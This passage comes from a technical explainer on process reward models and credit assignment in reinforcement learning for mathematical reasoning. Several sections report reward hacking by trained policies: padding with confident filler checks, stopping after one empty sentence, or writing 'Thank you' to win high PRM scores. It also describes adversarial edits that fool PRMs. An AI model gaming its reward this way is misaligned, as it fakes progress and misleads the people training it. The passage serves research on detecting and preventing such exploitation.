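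Three experts had to agree on each label. When the first three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more, and they discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The discarded solutions may include some of the hardest, so a PRM could do worse in practice than its score suggests. The labels also show that lucky solutions like C are far more common on hard problems. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained an error in the grade-school set, compared with 51.8% in the hardest set.

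Qwen's PRMs from 2025 remain strong on this test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the best overall of the models it compared, although the paper's own method did 4.2% better on one of the four sets. But Qwen's PRMs score lower than o1-mini did as a prompted critic.

RewardBench 2 tests reward models that score whole responses. Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Outside the ties group, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of responses. They wanted harder material and collected new prompts from people, but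 the change from two responses to four could explain part of the drop. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would beat all three bad responses only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

The original RewardBench had become a poor guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on it correlated with worse trained policies. Malik and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and performance in later use. RewardBench 2 is therefore a better way to shortlist reward models, but its scores measure only how well a model judges a fixed set of responses, and in training the model will judge whatever the policy writes.

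### Accurate scores that barely differ

A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own solutions, but a reward model's accuracy doesn't measure how large those differences are. Suppose the designer of the pens reward wants sound working in any notation, and two reward models score the four solutions as follows.

| | A | D | C | B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
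| Second scorer | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.001 |

Suppose two reward models rank the same solutions in the same order, with the sound ones on top, but the gaps between the second model's scores are a tenth as large. Their accuracy is identical. If training uses each reward minus the group average, the second model's advantages are also a tenth as large as the first's.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect using the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one problem. If $y$ and $y'$ are two responses sampled independently from the policy, the variance is

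$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big].$$

They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, averaged over the training problems. Reducing the variance to a hundredth, as in the table, multiplies this minimum time by about 4.6. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still be arbitrarily slow.

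Razin and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and general instructions instead of mathematics. They treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five more reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and standard ones. They made another reward by shrinking the gaps between the true scores while keeping their order. The table describes three of the five learned models and the two perfectly accurate rewards (the true reward and the one with smaller gaps), all on a common scale.

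| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on standard responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from standard responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, but this means little because the comparison covered only a handful of rewards, including one built to be accurate but slow. Accuracy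 mattered more later in training, when policies trained on the learned models stopped improving sooner and could start to get worse.

Those main experiments used the RLOO algorithm, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so solutions in the pens example would get exactly the same advantages under either scorer. But dividing by a small standard deviation also enlarges irrelevant differences between scores. If rewording a solution can lower its score by 0.05, D might fall from 0.52 to 0.47 under the second scorer and end up below C. The same drop wouldn't change the order under the first scorer. A small spread is therefore still a warning sign with GRPO.

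The spread also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Training with the reward model that had the widest spread increased that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the highest true reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse and those with 92% or more improved it. Accuracy therefore predicts only coarsely whether training will improve a policy.

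A designer can measure the spread of a reward model's scores with little compute by sampling several of the policy's solutions to each of a few hundred training problems and scoring them. If people also label some of those solutions, the same sample shows how accurate the reward model is on the policy's own responses. A reward model that does well on both measures gives useful scores for the policy's present output, but those scores may still depend on the wrong features.

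### Changing the wording, then the logic

Controlled edits can show which features affect the score. Replacing "4 × £2 = £8" in solution A with "four groups at £2 each come to £8" shouldn't change the score. Changing the problem to 15 pens but keeping the same solution should lower the score sharply, because the solution now has the wrong number of groups.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) built such a test from ProcessBench solutions. GPT-4o wrote eight kinds of edits, four that kept the meaning and four that broke the link between the problem and a sound solution. A model checked the edits, and people reviewed those that changed the score by more than 0.5. The team tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They used the lowest step score for Qwen, which detects the first error, and the last step score for Skywork, which estimates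 the chance of success. The table gives the average change in score for six of the eight edits.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach the solution to another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |

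Edits that kept the meaning changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The PRMs detected logical faults much less consistently, and each gave high scores to many corrupted solutions. It is less clear which PRM misses which fault, because the paper's text conflicts with its averages. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes solutions paired with the wrong problem and Qwen mostly overlooks them, but Qwen's average score fell more.

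Some of the edits are also debatable. One example adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 but never uses it. A strict grader would object, but the addition doesn't affect the calculation. Designers who write their own edits should introduce errors that change the result, and start with solutions that score highly, since a score near zero can barely fall. They should also compare the effect of rewording with the usual score gap between the policy's solutions, because a change of 0.05 that is harmless for the first pens scorer is serious for the second.

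If a PRM passes this test, its scores respond to the errors but not to the style changes that the test's designer thought to include. An automated search can look for failures the designer didn't think of, and researchers with access to the PRM's parameters can use its gradients to find text that raises the scores of wrong solutions.

### What a collection of failures can certify

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that turn a right answer into a wrong one and still raise the score. They sorted the edits into 25 cells, by five kinds and five sizes, and kept the most damaging example in each. On grade-school problems, they found 44 such edits for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM when the solution's score was the average of its step scores, and one when it was the lowest step score.

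The successful edits changed the final answer and then added confident checking steps. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.80. Changing its answer to £4 lowers the last score to 0.3 and the average to 0.60. If $k$ steps have an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r).$$

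Adding six empty checks that score 0.95 each would raise the wrong solution's average score by 0.23 to 0.83, above the original's. Its lowest step score would stay at 0.3. The method of combining step scores is therefore part of the reward model and needs testing with it.

The number of successful attacks can be misleading. For another PRM, the search found hundreds of edits that raised the score, but none raised it by more than 0.005. Shihab and Afrin also tried to test Skywork's PRM, but their software couldn't read the model's output and returned zero for every score. Someone who looked only at the number of successful attacks could have concluded that the PRM was perfectly robust.

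Repairing the failures in 96% of cells can reduce the danger by much less than 96%. When Shihab and Afrin repaired 96% of a simulated set of 576 cells of known severity, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. If someone has proved that every possible edit in the repaired cells is nearly harmless, coverage limits the share of cells that can still be dangerous, but not the severity of the worst failure, which may lie in a cell that nobody searched.

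Limiting the worst case requires knowing how far any possible edit can be from a tested one. If that distance is at most $d$, the score gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every tested edit gains at most $\varepsilon$, then no edit can gain more than $\varepsilon + Ld$. The proof is simple, but nobody has a reliable measure of distance between all possible pieces of reasoning. When Shihab and Afrin used rough estimates in the formula, the limit stayed at 0.48 until they had covered all 25 cells, although the largest gain they had observed was 0.294.

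Known failures can still be used to repair a reward model. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen PRM on the edits they had found and attacked it again on 54 other problems. The share of problems with a successful attack fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. Fine-tuning on random attacks worked just as well, so the improvement came from the fine-tuning and not from the careful sorting of attacks. All the failures used in the repair involved added checking steps, and the team didn't train a policy against the repaired PRM.

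### A short training run

A list of edits can't reproduce what happens in training, where the policy tries many responses and repeats whatever scores well. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. PRM scores were the only reward, and the team tracked accuracy separately. They summarize the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two PRMs they used failed in different ways.

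With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246, and the trained one averaged 0.641. Rewording brought this down to 0.472, so style accounted for

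$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = 43\%$$

of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but that doesn't make it better reasoning, since the answers to the training problems were still nearly all wrong.

With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake for the PRM to penalize. Taking the lowest step score prevents padding, but it also makes it safe to write almost nothing. Rewording had barely changed this PRM's scores, and it had resisted the gradient-based search, but it still failed completely as a reward.

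These runs covered two PRMs and one small policy. The problems were so hard for that policy that its accuracy had little room to fall, and it produced correct solutions too rarely for training to favor them over empty ones. The results show that a PRM's score can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but not how often this would happen with a stronger policy or easier problems. The 43% figure also comes from a smaller Skywork model than the one that passed the rewording test, so it doesn't prove that a PRM can pass that test and still reward style in training.

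Agrawal, Liu and Huang (*VeriGate*, 2026) provide evidence from easier problems and a larger policy. They multiplied the step scores from Qwen's PRM to get one reward per solution, then compared policies trained with this reward to policies trained with a final-answer checker. The table gives each policy's accuracy.

| Policy size | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Answer checker | 71.11% | 39.80% |
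| 1.5 billion | PRM | 31.16% | 14.20% |
| 7 billion | Answer checker | 92.33% | 61.67% |
| 7 billion | PRM | 92.00% | 61.00% |

Replacing the answer checker with the PRM cut the smaller policy's accuracy on GSM8K by 40 points but hardly affected the larger policy's. This may be because the larger policy already solved most of these problems, so the solutions the PRM scored highly were usually correct. A designer should therefore run the test with the policy that will be trained, or one of similar ability, on problems of the intended difficulty.

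The smaller policy also did better with a PRM that is worse at finding errors. Math-Shepherd's PRM averages 31.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's, but the policy trained with Math-Shepherd's PRM reached 36.2% on MATH-500. This is only one comparison, but it is a good reason not to choose a PRM by its benchmark score alone. Using the Qwen PRM only on problems where every sampled solution had failed the answer check avoided the damage and gave a GSM8K accuracy of 71.00%.

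Agrawal and colleagues also scored the trained policies with a PRM that wasn't used in training. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained with Qwen's PRM got an average score of 0.51 from that PRM and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. A policy trained with their own method, which uses step scores only when every solution fails, got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Each policy solved fewer than 2% of the problems. When right answers are too rare to measure progress, a high score from the training PRM and a low score from another can give early warning that the policy is exploiting the training PRM, though both PRMs may have the same flaw.

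A useful trial run needs some problems that the policy can already solve, reliable answers that are not used in the reward, and a second run with an answer checker for comparison. The designer should read the highest-scoring responses at regular intervals, because patterns such as identical opening sentences are easier to spot in the text than in an average score. If the score and true accuracy rise together, the reward model has worked for that policy over that number of steps. A longer run or a more capable policy may still expose a weakness, so the designer should keep measuring true accuracy during full training.

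## Dividing the reward among steps and tokens

Even with a good checker or reward model, the algorithm has to turn its scores into an advantage for every token. GRPO uses a single number per solution, which requires only averaging the group's rewards, but it penalizes B's correct steps along with its wrong discount. *Credit assignment* means working out which steps were responsible for the result. Most of the finer methods estimate how much each step changed the chance of success, and they differ in how they get that estimate and what resources it takes.

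### Credit as a change in value

Adding a step to a solution has only one immediate effect, which is to make the text longer. The expected reward after the step is therefore the value of the longer text, plus any reward paid for the step itself. If $r_t$ is that reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the text after the step, the advantage is

$$A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

With an outcome reward, $r_t$ is zero until the last step, when it equals the final reward. No reward follows the last step, so the value after it is zero.

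For the pens problem, continuations put the value at 5/8 at the start, 6/8 after "4 groups", 7/8 after the correct full price and 1/8 after C's wrong one. Subtracting successive values gives these credits:

| | Groups | Full price | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| B | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 | −0.625 |
| C | +0.125 | −0.625 | +0.875 | +0.375 |

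The intermediate values cancel, so each row adds up to the final reward minus 5/8. The last column shows the credit each step would get if every step received the same amount, measured from the same starting point.

On average, equal credit pushes the policy in the same direction as value differences do. Solutions that write £8 succeed seven times in eight, so their equal credit averages 7/8 − 5/8, or +0.25. Those that write £6 average −0.5. The gap is 0.75, the same as between +0.125 and −0.625 in the table. But a single solution that writes £8 gets either +0.375 or −0.625, depending on whether it succeeds, whereas the value difference is always +0.125. Finer credit therefore removes noise, and longer solutions have more noise to remove.

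Value-based credit doesn't make the policy reason more soundly, because it rewards steps for raising the chance of success, whether or not they are valid. These credits are the same as progress scores, so C's forgotten discount again gets the highest credit, +0.875. Estimating the values more accurately would only make that number more precise.

### A learned value estimate

PPO usually combines the predictions of its value model by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which adds up the present change in value and the later ones, with less weight on those further away:

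$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and for reasoning it is often 1. The other parameter, $\lambda$, controls how far the credit relies on the value model. Solution C shows the effect:

| λ | Groups | Full price (wrong) | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.125 | −0.625 | +0.875 |
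| 0.5 | +0.03 | −0.19 | +0.875 |
| 1 | +0.375 | +0.25 | +0.875 |

When λ is 1, the credit is the final reward minus the value just before the step. Errors in later predictions can't affect it, but luck later in the solution can. The wrong price, for example, gets positive credit because C succeeded. When λ is 0, the credit depends entirely on two neighbouring predictions. PPO normally applies λ per token. With λ at 0.95, a change in value 50 tokens later counts for only 8% of its size, which may be one reason PPO did so much better after DeepSeek-AI tuned λ.

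A low λ is useful only if the value model is accurate. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested that accuracy by sampling 256 continuations from each intermediate point and treating the share of right answers as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics, few of the value model's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value at first, though about 65% were later. The value model often rated hopeless positions as promising and vice versa. When the team sampled five next steps from the same point, it picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorized typical openings and couldn't generalize to the more varied steps that follow.

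The usual check, *explained variance*, would not have revealed this. It measures the share of the variation in final rewards that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained value model. But a model can probably score well on this measure by recognizing which problems are hard, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one on the same problem. Designers who use PPO should therefore test the value model on alternative next steps. They also need more memory, since a value model for a 7-billion-parameter policy takes about 112 gigabytes together with its optimizer.

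### Sampled continuations

VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO and replaces the value model with the counting method from the pens example. At each boundary between reasoning steps, it feeds the problem and the partial solution back to the current policy and samples $K$ continuations, nine by default. If $R(\eta_k)$ is the final reward of continuation $k$, the estimated value is

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k).$$

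A step's advantage is the value estimate after it minus the estimate before it, plus any reward for the step. Every token in the step receives this advantage. The policy doesn't train on the continuations, which are used only to estimate values. In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang instead writes VinePPO's advantage as the final reward minus the value at each point, which is the λ = 1 formula. That would give C's wrong price an advantage of +0.25, whereas the original formula gives −0.625.

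The estimates are correct on average for any $K$, but with nine continuations they are nearly as noisy as step labels made from eight continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, which means that much of the sampling measures credits close to zero. The estimates improve towards the end of a solution, when the result is nearly settled and the continuations mostly agree. In a test with a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, accuracy rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

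The main drawback is the time spent generating text. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for the 7-billion-parameter policy and up to five times as long for the smaller one, though both policies reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time. The number of continuations also grows with the number of steps. For example, eight ten-step solutions to one problem share a starting point and have nine more points each, which makes 73 points to evaluate. At nine continuations per point, that is 657 continuations. The chains of thought in these experiments were short by current standards, and a solution of 20,000 tokens would have far more points to evaluate.

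### Segments and trees

Dividing each solution into fewer pieces reduces the number of continuations needed. Segment policy optimization (SPO) divides a chain of thought where it moves from one subproblem to another, such as from setting up an equation to solving it, and estimates one advantage per segment. With three segments per solution instead of ten steps, the eight solutions need 17 value estimates, or 153 continuations. But every token in a segment receives the same credit. If C's wrong price and its final answer fell in one segment, their credits of −0.625 and +0.875 would combine into +0.25, and training would reinforce the mistake along with the lucky omission.

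TEMPO, another method that Zhang describes, arranges the samples as a tree. It starts several continuations at points where the solution could go different ways, then checks the final answer at the end of each branch. Each result helps estimate the value at every fork above it, so TEMPO doesn't need to train a separate value model. Passing estimates up from one fork to the next reduces noise but adds some approximation error.

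Any such tree must weight each branch by how often the policy takes it. Suppose that after "4 groups" the policy writes £8 five times in six and £6 otherwise. The value at the fork is then 5/6 × 7/8 + 1/6 × 1/8 = 6/8, as before. If a designer forced one branch of each kind, so that both get tested, and took a plain average, the value would be 1/2. The credit for writing £8 would triple, from +0.125 to +0.375, even though the policy already writes it most of the time.

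### Removing or replacing a step

Value differences credit a step for what it added to the steps before it. A step can also matter less because a later one makes it unnecessary, and *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, take this into account. Let $v(S)$ be the expected reward when the solution contains only the steps in set $S$. The share of step $i$ among $n$ steps is

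$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all the steps. This is the gain from adding the step, averaged over every order in which the steps could be added.

Suppose the policy succeeds 5/8 of the time with neither of A's first two steps, 6/8 with only the number of groups, 7/8 with only the full price, and 7/8 with both, because the number of groups is no longer needed once the full price is known. The number of groups adds 1/8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is the average, 1/16. The full price adds 2/8 if it comes first and 1/8 if it comes second, so its share is 3/16. The two shares add up to the whole gain of 2/8. Deleting one step at a time would instead give the number of groups no credit and the full price 1/8, leaving half of the gain unassigned.

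Exact Shapley values need a result for every subset of steps, which is 8 for three steps and over a million for twenty. SCAR, which applies Shapley values to segments of reasoning, therefore evaluates only a sample of the subsets. Deleting steps can also leave text the policy would almost never write, such as a solution that opens with "a quarter off leaves £6", and its success rate from there may reveal little about how it normally reasons.

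Replacing a step keeps the text natural. In InT, short for self-proposed interventions, the model proposes a change to a step and checks whether it affects the result. If it replaces C's £6 with £8, the success rate rises from 1/8 to 7/8, which identifies the mistake. But the model has to produce the right replacement, which may be difficult if it made the mistake because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

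Replacement doesn't solve the problem of lucky answers either. Suppose the model repairs only C's last step by taking a quarter off £6. The answer becomes £4.50, which is wrong, so the repair makes the omission look valuable.

### The probability of the reference answer

Checking how likely the policy thinks the right answer is at each point takes less computation than sampling continuations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, insert the reference answer $y^*$ after the problem $x$ and the first $k$ steps, and calculate its average log-probability per token under the policy:

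$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x, s_{1:k}, y^*_{<t}\big).$$

A step earns credit only if it sets a new record. With $h_k$ as the highest value so far, starting from $h_0 = \ell_0$, the gain of step $k$ is

$$g_k = \max(\ell_k - h_{k-1},\, 0).$$

The rule prevents a solution from gaining credit by making the answer less likely and then more likely again. Suppose the probability of "6" is 0.5 at the start of solution C, 0.6 after "4 groups", 0.2 after the wrong price and 0.95 at the end. The gains are 0.18, 0 and 0.46. The mistake is not penalized, and the lucky last step again gets the most credit.

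The gains add up to $\max_k \ell_k - \ell_0$, the improvement from the start to the best point. Wang and colleagues calculate the gains step by step, but then add them into one score, normalize it within the group, and give every reasoning token in the solution the same advantage. All solutions to a problem share the same $\ell_0$, so their scores differ only in how likely the reference answer became at each solution's best point. The update therefore divides credit between solutions, and within a solution it only separates the reasoning from the rest of the response.

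For the eight ten-step solutions, the method needs about 80 scoring passes and a reference answer, but no new text. A policy can come close to the answer and then write a different one, so a high score doesn't mean the solution is right. The team therefore kept separate rewards for the final answer and the format. In one comparison, the full method beat answer-only GRPO on all eight datasets, but it also trained directly on its own correct solutions, and each result came from a single run. Single runs are common in this field. Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment in full, and 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents reported repeated training runs.

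### Bringing in the scores of a process reward model

A PRM scores each step, but the algorithm still has to combine the scores. The standard approach assigns each score to the last token of its step and zero to all other tokens. A step's *return*, the sum of its own score and all later ones, then replaces the final reward in the advantage. GRPO has a version of this that first normalizes all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its step onwards.

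If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can increase it by adding filler steps. Suppose a PRM scores B's steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 1.9. Adding three filler steps, such as "let me check that this is reasonable", that each score 0.9 raises the total to 4.6.

| | Groups | Full price | Wrong discount | Filler | Filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
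| Return as a sum, without filler | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | | | |
| Return as a sum, with filler | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Return as a minimum, with filler | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filler raises the wrong discount's return from 0.1 to 2.8. Subtracting the group's average step score from every step's score helps only when the filler scores below that average.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue for the minimum shown in the last row. Researchers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score, so training on the sum optimizes a different quantity from the one the PRM is good for. The sum also grows with the number of steps, while the minimum stays within the range of a single score. In their method, PURE, the worst step and every step before it get the lowest score as their return, and later steps get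 zero. The earlier steps are included because they led the policy to the worst one. B's correct steps therefore get the same return as its wrong discount, which loses some of the detail the PRM provides.

To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE changes the scores before adding them up:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

A low temperature $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, B's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999, which add up to almost exactly the minimum score. If all three scores were 0.9, each would become 0.3 and the returns would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. In a sound solution whose steps score about the same, the early steps therefore get more credit for no good reason.

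One solution from the team's training runs had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Before a baseline was subtracted, the sum gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave every calculation step a negative advantage. A policy trained this way learns to plan and never calculate. With the minimum, all nine advantages were between −0.05 and −0.32, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

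Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems, using a PRM they built from PRM800K. Some runs used only the PRM, some used only an answer checker, and some added the checker to the PRM for a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks for the runs that used the minimum.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Checker only | PRM and some checking |
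|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

When the reward was the sum of raw PRM scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen to around 30, well below the untrained model's. This is strong evidence against summing raw PRM scores. The advantage of the combined reward is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the four-point lead over the PRM alone came from AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combined reward and 60.0% with the PRM alone. The gains for the other two models were spread more evenly across benchmarks.

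The figures also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't reflect what happened later. Every run that relied on the PRM alone ended in reward hacking. In one, at step 270, the PRM reward rose while true accuracy fell sharply, and the policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a harmless opening can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained with Qwen's PRM exploited the minimum in much the same way. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

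Subtracting an average reward per step as the baseline caused another failure. Solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the policy began to write each solution as one very long step. Averaging over tokens, and dividing by the maximum allowed length instead of the actual length, fixed the problem.

The combined reward could also fail. In a run with the PRM rewards doubled, the policy started producing long, repetitive responses at step 361 that still ended in the right answer, and the checker accepted them. Training collapsed four steps later. Giving such responses zero reward hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

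### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Step rewards can speed up learning without changing what the policy ultimately learns to do, provided they have a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 under the name *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the *potential*, that assigns a number to every partial solution, and pays each step the change in potential:

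$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a solution with $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If finished solutions all have a potential of zero, what remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$. That number depends only on the problem, so every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

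The credits for A, B and C are an example of potential-based shaping, with the value as the potential and $\gamma$ set to 1. C's last step receives its final reward of 1 plus a change in potential of 0 − 1/8, which gives the +0.875 in the first table. Potential-based shaping can make learning less noisy, but it can't make A better than C, because both still total +0.375.

The result holds only if the potential depends on nothing but the problem and the text so far, and stays fixed while a solution accrues its rewards. The potential must also be zero at every ending, including when a response is cut off at the length limit. The algorithm must add up the extra rewards with the same discount as the original reward, without rescaling them separately. Even under these conditions, the guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, not to the policy a run of a few hundred steps will produce,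 and any faults in the original reward remain.

Ordinary PRM rewards break these conditions because the policy receives the scores themselves, not the changes between them. B's total rose from 1.9 to 4.6 only because it had more steps. A designer can instead treat each score as the potential after its step, set the potential to zero at the start and end, and reward each change in potential. The padded version of B then earns +0.9, 0, −0.8, +0.8, 0 and −0.9. The total is zero, the same as without the filler.

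After the conversion, the PRM can also no longer change the goal. A designer who uses a PRM to detect C's unsound working needs the total extra reward to differ between A and C, and potential-based shaping rules that out. PURE's minimum explicitly changes the goal. The step rewards in conditional reward modelling telescope, but they add up to the predicted log-probability of success, which varies between solutions. The same is true of the information gains, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that their method preserves the best policy. In all these cases the policy can gain reward from errors in the scores, so preventing this depends on an accurate reward model or checked answers.

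### What a credit score can establish

All these methods put a number on a step, but the numbers don't mean the same thing. Zhang, whose survey covers 69 papers, proposes defining credit as the difference between what happened after an action $a$ and what would have happened after a reference action $a'$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \,\big|\, \text{same state},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big].$$

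Here $q$ describes how the designer picks the reference action. The protocol $\rho$ fixes everything that happens afterwards, including the policy that continues, the length limit, the verifier and the handling of randomness. Changing either one changes the question, so two different figures can both be correct. C's £6 lowers the expected reward by 0.75 compared with writing £8, and by 0.625 compared with what the policy would usually write.

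An experiment can measure this difference directly. The designer restores the exact state before the step, runs each action from there, and continues both runs under the same protocol. Zhang shows that the average difference between the paired results is an unbiased estimate of the causal effect under that protocol, provided both actions are possible in that state and mean the same thing in each run.

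Logs of past runs may not be enough even to tell whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent can run either of two commands, A or B. The environment has a setting that is on in half of the runs and doesn't appear in the log. The agent runs B whenever the setting is on and A whenever it is off, and every run succeeds. Two environments in which the commands have very different effects could produce this same log.

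| | Success if the agent always ran A | Success if it always ran B | Effect of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always works, A works only with the setting off | 50% | 100% | +0.5 |
| A always works, B works only with the setting on | 100% | 50% | −0.5 |

No amount of such data can distinguish the two worlds, because the log never contains a run where the agent chose the other command. A larger judge reading the same text would have the same problem. To draw causal conclusions from logs, the designer must be able to assume that nothing outside the record influenced both the choice and the result, and that the agent sometimes took each action in every recorded situation.

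Written reasoning usually comes close to the favourable case, since the problem and the partial solution contain almost everything that matters. But feeding the text back to the model doesn't restore its internal state exactly, and small numerical differences can affect the continuation. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to measure this noise. VinePPO's credits are therefore estimates for continuations from re-fed text. Scores from PRMs, judges and PPO's value model are only predictions unless someone has compared them with the results of restored branches.

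Dividing the reward is harder for agents because much of the relevant state lies outside the text. Suppose an agent orders the 12 pens from an online shop and redeems a discount code that works only once. If the designer gives the agent the log up to that point and lets it try again, the shop rejects the code, and a good step appears to fail. Websites also change between runs, and requests time out. A step can turn out badly even though it was the best choice given what the agent could see. Most methods judge steps by their results and don't separate poor decisions from missing information. Of the 42 papers in the audit, 10 had a mechanism for handling an environment the agent can only partly see, though the two people who coded the papers agreed less on this label than on most others.

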